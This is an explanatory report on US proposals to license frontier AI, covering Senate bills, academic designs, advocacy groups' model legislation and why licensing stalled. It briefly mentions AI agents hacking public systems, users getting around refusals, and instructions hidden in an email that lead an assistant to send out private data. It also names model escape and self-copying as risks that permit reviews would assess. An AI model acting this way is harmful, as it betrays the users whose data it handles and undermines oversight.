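The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. No committee had revised it a year later, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action in mid-2026. The bill gained one more cosponsor, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, in March 2026, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

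In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) linked to the 2025 text as the bill they wanted passed, and there is no sign that they had changed it. The week before the letter, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The senators cited recent cases of "rogue AI agent swarms" breaking into public websites and systems (AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision) and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

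These incidents were a good argument for government testing, but the bill would have addressed them only in part. The Energy Department might have found before release that a model was prone to break into other computers, and could have warned the developer and Congress, but it could not have kept the model off the market for that reason. If a developer was using its own agents internally, the ban on deployment would not have applied.

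The request also came at a bad time. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. President Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the elections.

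Hawley then returned to liability, which he had favored in May 2023. At a Senate hearing on September 30, he called for new AI regulation and promoted a coming bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that both the developers and the operators of agents would face civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents.

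## Academic designs for a frontier AI license

Academic researchers have tried to specify what a developer would have to show to get a license, which neither Altman nor the two senators explained in any detail. An early and much-cited attempt is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 23 coauthors published in July 2023, the month of the second Senate hearing. Several of the coauthors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so some of their employers would have needed the license. According to a note in the paper, the coauthors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

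### Three premises

The argument begins with the claim that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Several language models had improved this way at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers dispute that these jumps are real, but the argument doesn't depend much on them, because nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do. Users also find new abilities after release, such as solving harder problems when told to reason step by step.

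The second premise is that developers cannot reliably make a released model safe. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send out the user's private data. Better training would not fully solve this, because the harm often depends, as Hirono pointed out, on how people use the model, and the developer can't foresee that.

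The third premise is that models spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model that February, users posted them on public websites within a week. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 fine-tuning Llama to imitate ChatGPT, although later work found that models trained this way did not match ChatGPT.

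*Frontier AI Regulation* concludes that rules for particular uses, such as the ones IBM wanted, would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed because criminals would ignore the rules. It therefore argues that regulators need to act before a model is released, and possibly before it is trained.

The case for licensing depends mostly on the third premise, that models spread. If they did not, a regulator could wait for trouble and then order the company to switch its model off. The first premise is both a reason for licensing and a problem for it, because tests can miss dangerous capabilities, as Amodei also told the Senate.

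### Where licensing enters

The paper proposes three building blocks for regulation. The first is a process in which developers, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives write safety standards, which governments could later make mandatory. The second is visibility for regulators through reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to make developers comply. The options, from mildest to strictest, are voluntary certification, an authority that can fine violators or name them publicly, and licensing.

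Developers would need a deployment license to release a new frontier model widely, and would keep it only while they met the safety standards. They would have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, check how reliably it does what people intend, and let outside experts examine it. They would also have to continue monitoring it after release. The assessed risk would determine what they could do with the model.

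| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Release it with limits on who gets the weights, and watch it closely for perhaps 12 months |
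| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it unreleased, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

Unlike the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, the last row provides a reason to refuse a license to a company that has all the right programs but a dangerous model. But the boundaries between the rows are vague. The paper gives no figure for how likely or how large a harm must be to count as severe, and it describes the available tests as immature.

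A development license would cover training, because thieves could steal a model before its release, or a developer might never release it and instead use it to create inventions to sell. To get this license, a developer might need good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. Regulators could later add stricter standards. One would require developers to train small versions of a model first, to predict what the full version could do. Another would limit each new run to some multiple of the compute used to train the largest model known to be safe. If that model took 2 × 10^25 operations and the multiple were five, the next run could use up to 10^26, or less if algorithms had become more efficient. In May 2023, Altman wanted models to pass safety standards before they were trained, but he left open how an untrained model could do so. These standards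 partly answer that question.

*Frontier AI Regulation* leaves open which models would need a license. One option is to set a threshold of 10^26 operations, probably more than any training run had used when the paper was published. A formula could lower the threshold as algorithms improved. Another option is to cover only models more capable than those already shown to be safe. Either way, narrow models would be exempt, including systems like one the paper mentions, a drug-discovery system that researchers used to generate more than 40,000 toxic molecules. The paper leaves such systems to other laws, on the grounds that anyone who builds one to cause harm has an obvious intent.

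### The authors' reservations

The paper supports licensing only for the riskiest activities, and only if there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It argues that licensing the systems of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk.

They also worried that licensing could slow research, including safety research, and concentrate power in the few companies that held licenses, and that a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse it. They thought companies might move to countries with looser rules, so they suggested regulating the models that people in a country use, wherever the developer is based. Some of them also wanted a different definition of frontier AI that covered any attempt to push past existing capabilities, so that nobody would have to judge a model's danger before deciding whether the rules applied.

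The whole plan assumes that training a frontier model will stay expensive. The authors expect that if millions of people could afford it, governments would have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

### A license to protect individual rights

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale worry more about people whom an AI system wrongly rejects, misjudges or manipulates than about pandemics. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they proposed a "presumption of unlawfulness" for high-risk AI, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They developed that idea into a licensing system in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). They take their definition of high risk from the European Union's draft AI Act. The definition covers AI in products such as cars and medical devices, and AI for purposes such as hiring, policing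 and border control.

A company would have to justify its system before selling it by showing that the system's decisions meet some standard. This is harder than explaining how the system reaches those decisions. A bank could accurately explain that its system turned down a borrower because of her religion, but it could not justify the decision.

The standards come mainly from Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The company would have to show, among other things, that its system is fair, accurate and secure, has a lawful basis, and uses only the data it needs for a declared purpose. An employer using AI to find the best candidate, for example, should not collect data on religion or on who might take maternity leave.

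Malgieri and Pasquale would license the same technology for one use and forbid it for another. Researchers found that people who searched Bing extensively for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have slight tremors in their mouse movements, which only machine learning could detect. Under the proposal, a health care provider could get a license to use this finding for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to discriminate against people with the disease could not.

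They argue for acting in advance partly on the grounds that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. They also point to Italy, where the data protection authority took action against the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, when many users already depended on it. Some suffered emotional distress, so the late ban harmed some of the people it was meant to protect. This is a good reason to review a system before release, but an agency would face the same problem whenever it revoked a license for a popular product.

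The proposal is looser than its strong presumption suggests. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies, perhaps once a system affects more than a million people, but a system with that many users has already been released, so it is too late to require approval before release. They mostly discuss high-risk AI but at one point extend the requirement to all AI systems. They also leave for later much of the work on the grounds for denying a license.

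Neither license could replace the other. A biased hiring system might pose no severe risk to public safety, and so pass *Frontier AI Regulation*'s tests. Malgieri and Pasquale's license would not cover training or internal use. It also fits general-purpose models poorly, because a company can't easily show that it has used only the data needed for a purpose when the model has no particular purpose.

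### Doubts about feasibility

Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could work in practice. For each, they asked whether the necessary technical methods exist, whether the government could administer it, whether it would reduce the harm it targets, and how much it would interfere with other goals.

Disclosure, registration, audits and licensing all have significant weaknesses. Disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect. Registration criteria may not track risk. Audits can be effective, but they are expensive and depend on independent auditors. Licensing has the same problems as registration and a harder one, which is that officials must decide in advance what is safe enough to approve.

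Guha and colleagues contrast AI testing with crash tests, which work because engineers know how cars are used and can reproduce common accidents. A general-purpose model is "taskless", so an examiner doesn't know which conditions to reproduce. This objection is weak against a license for hiring software, whose purpose is known. It is also weaker against *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposes testing for dangerous capabilities. An examiner can check whether a model can design a pathogen without knowing who will use the model, but still has to decide how much of that ability to allow for vaccine research.

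The practical objections apply to both designs. The government struggles to hire and keep technical staff. A single licensing agency would duplicate the work of existing regulators such as the FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024. A high threshold might not keep the number of applications down, because small models were already catching up with larger ones. Developers abroad could also ignore the rules.

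Guha and colleagues also doubt that licensing would do much to prevent biological attacks. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no scientific training used chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia produced much the same pointers. They suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might work better than controls on models.

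*Frontier AI Regulation* would judge the risk in the same way, counting a capability as dangerous only if it significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. It also calls for companies that make DNA to screen their orders. The two papers differ mainly on what future models will be able to do, which a comparison based on 2023 chatbots cannot settle.

They also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing may be infeasible and could even make the public less safe, by impeding useful safety research and leaving a few rich companies in control of the market. The brief prefers mandatory reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, so that officials learn about the risks first. That approach is sensible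 for problems like biased hiring software, but it is a poor way to discover that a model can help start a pandemic, since the first report might come after the outbreak. The brief also objects that a licensing agency would take months or years to set up, which *Frontier AI Regulation* treats as a reason to begin early.

### Designs from 2025

Newer academic work differs from earlier proposals more in how a government could enforce a license and defend it in court than in what an applicant must show. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining the regulatory scheme, so that only developers who accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier models.

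Other researchers would build the license into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would need a valid cryptographic license to carry out a very large training run, which a developer would get by passing an audit. The license could expire after a set time, so a regulator could revoke it by refusing to renew it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a license that expires after a set amount of computation, at which point the chip shuts down or slows. Either method would make evasion harder, because the restriction would still apply if the chip were moved to another country, but it would not restrict chips made without the mechanism.

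The legal question is whether US courts would allow a license. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) discuss a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a license to publish his encryption software. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech, but the Supreme Court never took up the issue. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if it protected more, they expect courts to accept licensing with suitable procedural safeguards. Malgieri and Pasquale are similarly hopeful, and compare an AI license to a parade permit.

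Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle. Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts want clear authority for an agency decision this important. The usual procedure for writing rules may also be too slow for AI. Mark and Scher also want developers to make a safety case for releasing a model before starting to develop it. As with Altman's proposal, a developer could offer only plans at that stage, so the agency would still need to examine the finished model.

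## Model legislation from advocacy groups: the Center for AI Policy's permit system

The academic proposals left Congress to turn their principles into a statute, but the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that had endorsed the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, drafted a model bill itself. It posted the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in March 2024 and formally announced it on April 9. A model bill has no legal force, and its backers hope that a member of Congress will introduce all or part of it. The group said in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) that the bill corresponded to one part of a 284-page action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI developers.

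When the group announced the bill, its staff had held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill, but no member of Congress had agreed to sponsor it. The bill still matters because it specifies details that Altman and the senators had left open, including who would decide on an application and how long they would have.

### The agency and its four tiers

The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. *RTFB*, a section-by-section commentary on the bill by the blogger thezvi, describes strict conflict-of-interest rules. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would help prevent regulatory capture but would also exclude many of the people who know the technology best. To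 attract other experts, the administration could hire faster than usual and pay 150 percent of base salary in many posts.

The administration would sort AI systems into four tiers of concern. Low-concern systems have no capabilities likely to pose a major security risk and would face no restrictions. At first, any system whose final training run used less than 10^24 operations would count as low-concern. Larger systems would start in the medium tier, which is for systems with a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability, such as substantially speeding up work on biological weapons.

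A system would be of high concern if it had at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if its capabilities were at or very near the frontier. The second condition would apply even to a model with no known dangers, on the grounds that people do not yet fully understand the threats from frontier systems. Because there will always be a frontier, some developers would always need permits.

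The bill's threshold of 10^24 operations, which thezvi thought too low, is a hundredth of the 10^26 that *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested as an option. A medium-concern developer above the threshold would have to register its training plan, test the model every month and report the results, but would not yet need a permit. If the model scored 80 percent or more on any of several benchmarks listed in the bill, it would be of high concern, and the developer would have to stop training and would need permits.

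This arrangement partly solves the timing problem with Altman's capability threshold. The bill would use compute to decide whom to monitor and test scores to decide who needs permission. But this approach depends on the benchmarks measuring the right things, and a model could acquire a dangerous skill in the weeks between tests.

The bill leaves most details of the fourth tier, for extremely high-concern systems, to the administration, which would have 12 months to define the tier and 30 months to set the requirements for deployment. It would have to consider, for example, whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned, meaning that it would reliably do what its developers intended, and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. No developer could have offered such a proof for a large language model in 2024. As thezvi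 observed, this amounts to a ban on deploying the most dangerous systems until there is a much better way to make them safe.

### Four permits

A developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights, and deployment. Systems that existed when the law took effect would be exempt.

| Permit | What it covers | What the administration would assess |
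|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of computing hardware | Checks on customers, cybersecurity and protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features named in the application | The highest capabilities intended and why they are safe; a theory predicting how capabilities will develop; a plan for surprises, including a full halt; a compute budget and schedule; protection against the model escaping |
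| Model weights | One set of weights | Knowledge of customers' identities, protection against theft, limits on access and the danger of the weights themselves |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a particular set of users | Evidence that the model is robustly aligned; plans to trace its use, monitor it and shut it down; the danger that it could copy itself, speed up AI research or help with weapons and hacking |

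Unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, the permit system would require a company to get permission to train a model and to keep its weights, even if it never released the model.

The training permit requirements also give the most detailed account so far of what an applicant can show before a model exists: a forecast, an explanation of why the forecast is safe, and a plan in case the forecast is wrong. One of the general scoring factors is the applicant's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", which favors companies that have trained large models before. Other factors include the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation, and its plans for liability insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents.

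The administration would write rules for scoring applications and update them at least once a year, but the bill does not set a passing score. The administration could require precautions such as outside audits, tests that try to break into the developer's systems, limits on compute, and insurance. If it did not require a precaution listed in the bill, it would have to explain why.

### The fast track

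Developers of systems that clearly posed little risk could use a fast-track form of less than two pages and would not pay a fee. The Center for AI Policy had suggested a similar "fast-track" exemption in October 2023 for uses such as autonomous transportation and fraud detection. The bill's list of examples also includes weather forecasting, navigation, search engines, recommendation engines, image generators and tools for finding mineral deposits.

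The list classifies systems by purpose, which creates a loophole. Jules Robins, who read the bill after thezvi asked for volunteers, warned that a model built for a narrow task might need broad abilities to do it well. For instance, a system for predicting supply and demand might work best if it could forecast much of what happens in the world. A two-page form makes sense for a company that adapts a small model to recommend films, but for anyone training a large model, capability would be a safer test than purpose.

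### One developer's application

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training would take 6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the threshold for medium concern. The company doesn't expect the model to come close to the frontier.

Before starting, the company registers who will train the model and where, the most compute training will use, and the model's purpose and final benchmark scores. It can only predict the scores, because the model hasn't been trained yet. The company doesn't need approval and begins training in November.

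The company tests the unfinished model each month. In late February, the model scores 82 percent on one of the listed benchmarks. The company reports the result and stops the run. To continue, it needs a training permit, a hardware permit for its cluster and a permit for the weights it already holds. A company that set out to train a frontier model would have needed these permits before it started.

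The company applies for all three on March 1. The administration randomly selects a panel of three "AI Judges", who are human officials appointed by the administrator. Private technical evaluators help them. The panel must answer within 60 days, by April 30. It can approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The bill accounts for the possibility that the administration may lack the capacity to meet the deadline. The company would then presumably have to keep waiting, since training without a permit would be a crime.

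In this case the panel approves the application on April 30, on the condition that an outside auditor examines the company's security. Training ends in June. On July 1 the company applies to deploy the model to business customers, and a second 60-day review ends on August 30. The two reviews add about four months to the project, not counting the time to prepare the applications.

If the panel refuses, the company can appeal to a board with fixed members, which may review the whole case from the beginning. If it loses there, it can go to court. If it wins, it will still need a new permit to make a substantial change to the model or its user base, or to add a feature that was not in its training application. Thezvi found it hard to tell what would count as a feature. A broad reading might cover even small changes to the software around the model, so the company would constantly be applying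 for permits.

### Clear rules or official judgment

The scoring system drew criticism even from supporters of a licensing law. thezvi thought the bill's considerations were a great start but that many should have been firm requirements. A company could spend a fortune preparing to train a model, try to score well on everything, and still not know what would get it approved. Because the panel could consider reputation, officials might also favor insiders or refuse someone the government disliked; thezvi gave Elon Musk as a possible example.

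He also saw why the drafters had left room for judgment. If a regulator must approve everyone who meets a fixed list of requirements, those requirements have to be strict enough to stop a company determined to evade them, which makes them needlessly harsh on everyone else. Still, the bill could have given applicants more certainty without giving up all discretion. For example, Congress could have made theft protection and a working shutdown plan compulsory, and left the panel to judge only whether the model was too dangerous.

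Thezvi objected to the appeals process for a different reason. Appeals in criminal cases protect innocent people from wrongful punishment, but the worst mistake a licensing body could make would be to approve a catastrophic model. A company that was denied a permit could appeal to the board and then to court, which would give it three chances at approval. Robins was less worried, because the bill would also give a second official at the administration legal standing to challenge an administrator who was not cautious enough.

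A political adviser whom thezvi consulted called the draft very professional but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one could start work and enforce the rules sooner. Thezvi was unsure, because a new agency might more easily attract talented staff and move quickly.

### Power to make the rules stricter

Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. He objected most to the section on how the administration would make its rules.

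A major federal rule normally takes effect only after a 60-day wait, which gives Congress time to reject it. The bill would let the administrator skip the wait if delay would create a major security risk, although Congress could still strike the rule down later. After Congress rejects a rule, an agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form. Under the bill, a rule would count as different if the administrator had changed at least one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. So if Congress rejected a rule that applied above 10^24 operations, the administrator could issue a stricter version that applied above 8 × 10^23. Thezvi, who defended most of the bill, agreed with Chilson on this point and wanted the provision removed.

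The bill would also bar judges from weakening or setting aside a rule that made the definitions or scoring stricter, unless there was clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Rules that loosened the requirements would get no similar protection, which would push the system toward stricter rules over time, even if those rules turned out to be useless. The administration would have to review its thresholds for high concern by September 1 each year, but only to see whether they were adequate, and thezvi wanted it to check whether they were still necessary too.

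Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the scheme an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would suppress speech in advance. Mark and Scher later reached nearly the opposite conclusion about licensing in general, but they assumed suitable procedural safeguards, and the proposal's limits on judicial review would make its safeguards harder to defend. Matt Mittelsteadt attacked a clause directing courts to amend any unconstitutional part of the law to reduce security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Thezvi considered the clause sensible. It might have had little effect, because US courts are generally reluctant to rewrite statutes.

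### Chilson's article and the group's reply

Chilson expanded on his criticism in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He argued that a powerful faction of "doomsayers" within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, was lobbying for agencies with alarming authority.

In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the center's executive director, Green-Lowe (2024), called the article deeply misleading. He denied that the bill would broadly regulate harmless systems such as weather models, and said that it explicitly exempted them. This is mostly right. A weather model below 10^24 operations would face no restrictions, and a larger one could use the fast track. But the fast track still requires a short application that an official has to approve, so larger models would not be fully exempt.

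Green-Lowe also rejected the claim that all open-source AI projects would have to track their users. He replied that such projects would not pay application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly so as not to disadvantage open approaches, but neither point is directly about tracking. An applicant for a deployment permit would be scored on its plan for tracing the model's use, and a developer that publishes its weights has no reliable way to do that. The two men also disputed how long the administration's emergency powers would last.

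The bill is inconsistent on open weights. By thezvi's count, a model with open weights would completely fail five of the eight considerations for deployment, because its developer could not monitor it, shut it down, trace its use, keep it out of particular countries or stop users from removing its safety training. Yet the bill forbids automatic refusals and has officials weigh the benefits of open collaboration. A panel that took the scoring seriously would almost never approve an open high-concern model. Thezvi thought that result was correct and that the bill should have stated it explicitly.

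### What became of the bill

Three months after announcing the bill, the Center for AI Policy turned to smaller requests. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), it acknowledged that the coming election and a short congressional calendar made major legislation difficult, and asked for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections.

The Center for AI Policy later supported a weaker form of prior review in a bipartisan bill led by Senator Mitt Romney. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the group praised the bill's 90-day deadline and its "presumption of approval", which would require the government to justify a refusal. The group's own bill instead required applicants to earn enough points for a permit. The group conceded that Romney's bill had come too late to pass in that Congress.

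In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a new model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which met several of the earlier objections. It exempted makers of narrow AI and developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. Private auditors would certify that a developer had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A federal Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

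The spending threshold was a large concession. On a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour, 10^24 operations cost about $1.7 million. That figure is not strictly comparable to the spending threshold, because a developer may spread its spending over many runs, but the new bill left out hundreds of companies that could have crossed the old line. It could also miss a dangerous model that was trained cheaply. Private auditors would ease the government's shortage of technical staff, provided that developers could not shop around for a lenient one.

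In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy called the new version of its bill "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but close to the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". The group invited congressional offices to use any part they liked and offered to leave its name off the result.

### A Narrow Path and New York's licensing bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published a stricter plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. It aimed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Developers would need a license to train a model above a compute threshold, and another for any new application that greatly increased an approved model's capabilities. Operators of large data centers would also need a license. In a later brief for British lawmakers, ControlAI proposed automatic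 approval for applications that did not significantly increase capabilities. This is a better filter than the Center for AI Policy's fast track because it depends on what the system can do.

The main difference is that ControlAI would ban some systems outright. Its briefs list prohibited capabilities, starting with AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and every developer would need a safety case showing that its system would not use its dangerous capabilities. In the American version, ControlAI applied these bans even to models below the regulatory thresholds. This would cover small but dangerous models, but it would be hard to enforce, because the developer of a model below the thresholds would have no reason to contact the regulator. Officials might learn of a violation only after the model had caused harm.

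New York's Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, which Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced as bill A8195 in 2023, was much broader in a different way. It would have required licenses for "high-risk" advanced AI systems, imposed an ethical code of conduct on those who built and ran them, and banned some systems. The definition of high risk did not depend on the size of the training run, so the bill could have covered fairly ordinary software in fields such as health care or finance. That made it more like Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal than the Center for AI Policy's. The bill did not become law. A state agency enforcing it might have spent most of its time on hospitals, banks and small software firms, while the few companies training frontier models could have trained them in another state.

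## Why licensing stalled in the United States after 2023

Congress passed no licensing law between the 2023 hearings and early 2026. The change of administration in January 2025 explains only part of the delay. By then, the Senate's leaders had already left licensing out of their plan for AI legislation, a Democratic governor had vetoed a milder state bill, and a group of senators had dropped its own licensing proposal.

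### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate, formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with another Democrat and two Republicans. That fall they held nine closed forums with more than 150 experts, including Altman, other technology executives, union leaders and civil rights advocates. The forums led to the group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024).

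The senators recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. On safety, they encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before deployment, but did not propose requiring permission. They went further on national security, asking committees to consider when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document.

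The senators described the roadmap as a list of areas of consensus, which suggests that licensing had too little support, but they did not say who had objected or why. They knew about the idea, because four colleagues had sent them a licensing proposal a month earlier. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reported that IBM, which had opposed Altman's approach in 2023, was among the companies that praised the roadmap. The Future of Life Institute responded by asking again for licensing of the most advanced systems. It warned that leaving the details to committees could delay a law until it was too late to be useful.

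### How Romney's proposal lost its license

In a letter of April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed a license limited to four extreme risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons (U.S. Senate, 2024). The license would have covered future models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or built for work in one of those four fields.

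A developer would have had to notify the government before training such a model and get a license before releasing it. Licenses would have come in tiers, so a developer could have published a low-risk model with open weights, while a riskier one might have gone only to vetted customers. The senators offered four options for the regulator: the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or a body like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American companies.

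Romney told Roll Call (2024) in June that the United States had still taken no regulatory action to restrict uses of AI that could have such consequences. On December 19 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It kept the compute threshold and added radiological weapons to the list of risks, but dropped the license, the tiers and the notice before training.

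Under the bill, a developer would test its model with an evaluation designed by a new office in the Department of Commerce, then send the office the results and a notice that it wanted to deploy. The evaluation would compare the model with what a person could do without a frontier model. The head of the office could open a review of up to 90 days and could prohibit deployment if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. The developer could then ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years.

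The bill would have given the office only a power to block deployment, so a developer that had tested its model and given notice could have proceeded unless the office prohibited it. The Secretary could have set timelines by regulation, possibly including a waiting period, but the bill did not require one. Senator Maggie Hassan's office promised a "presumption of approval" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. That phrase is not in the bill, although allowing deployment by default has much the same effect.

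Moran said that the sponsors had taken feedback from the technology industry, government and others. That feedback may have led them to drop the license, and they may also have wanted a bill that the next president would sign, but neither reason is documented. Trump had won the election six weeks earlier, and Romney hoped the bill would be a starting point for the incoming administration. The bill expired with that Congress two weeks later, and Romney left the Senate.

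### California's veto

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, including the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee these developers, but it would not have required them to obtain a license. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

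Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Brookings, a think tank, similarly objected to Altman's 2023 proposal, calling licensing especially insufficient if it covered only projects above a certain scale.

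Both of Newsom's objections apply to any license based on training compute, so the veto was also a setback for licensing. The first is a fair criticism of a law that covers only large models, but it is a reason to add rules for small dangerous ones. The second is weaker, because a general-purpose model that mostly drafts emails may also be able to help someone make a weapon, and the regulator has to examine the model to find out. Newsom himself did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing.

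Newsom faced political pressure to veto the bill. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described staunch resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, and Thierer told a House committee that many Democrats in Congress had written to ask for a veto. It is unclear how much this pressure influenced Newsom.

The state laws that followed are better evidence of what industry would accept. Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both mainly require developers to publish how they manage severe risks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from both bills before they became law, in New York after fierce opposition. Licensing would have been a heavier burden on developers than outside evaluations, so it had little chance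 of passing.

### The Trump administration and Altman's reversal

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. The order had required some developers to send reports to the government but had not created a licensing system. More importantly, Congress could no longer expect the president to sign a licensing bill. Trump's next order on AI, dated January 23, 2025, and reprinted by Counsel Stack, revoked policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and made global AI dominance the country's goal. The AI Action Plan that the White House released in July opened with a call to remove red tape.

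On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Senate for the first time in two years. Fortune (2025) described his audience as largely friendly and deferential. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, asked how harmful it would be if the country created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

Cruz had phrased the question so that few executives would have defended approval, but other remarks that day also showed little support for it. Brad Smith of Microsoft warned against "pre-approval requirements" because they would slow innovation (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). In September 2023 he had favored a license to deploy. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he did not think anybody, even on his side, was proposing European-style approval.

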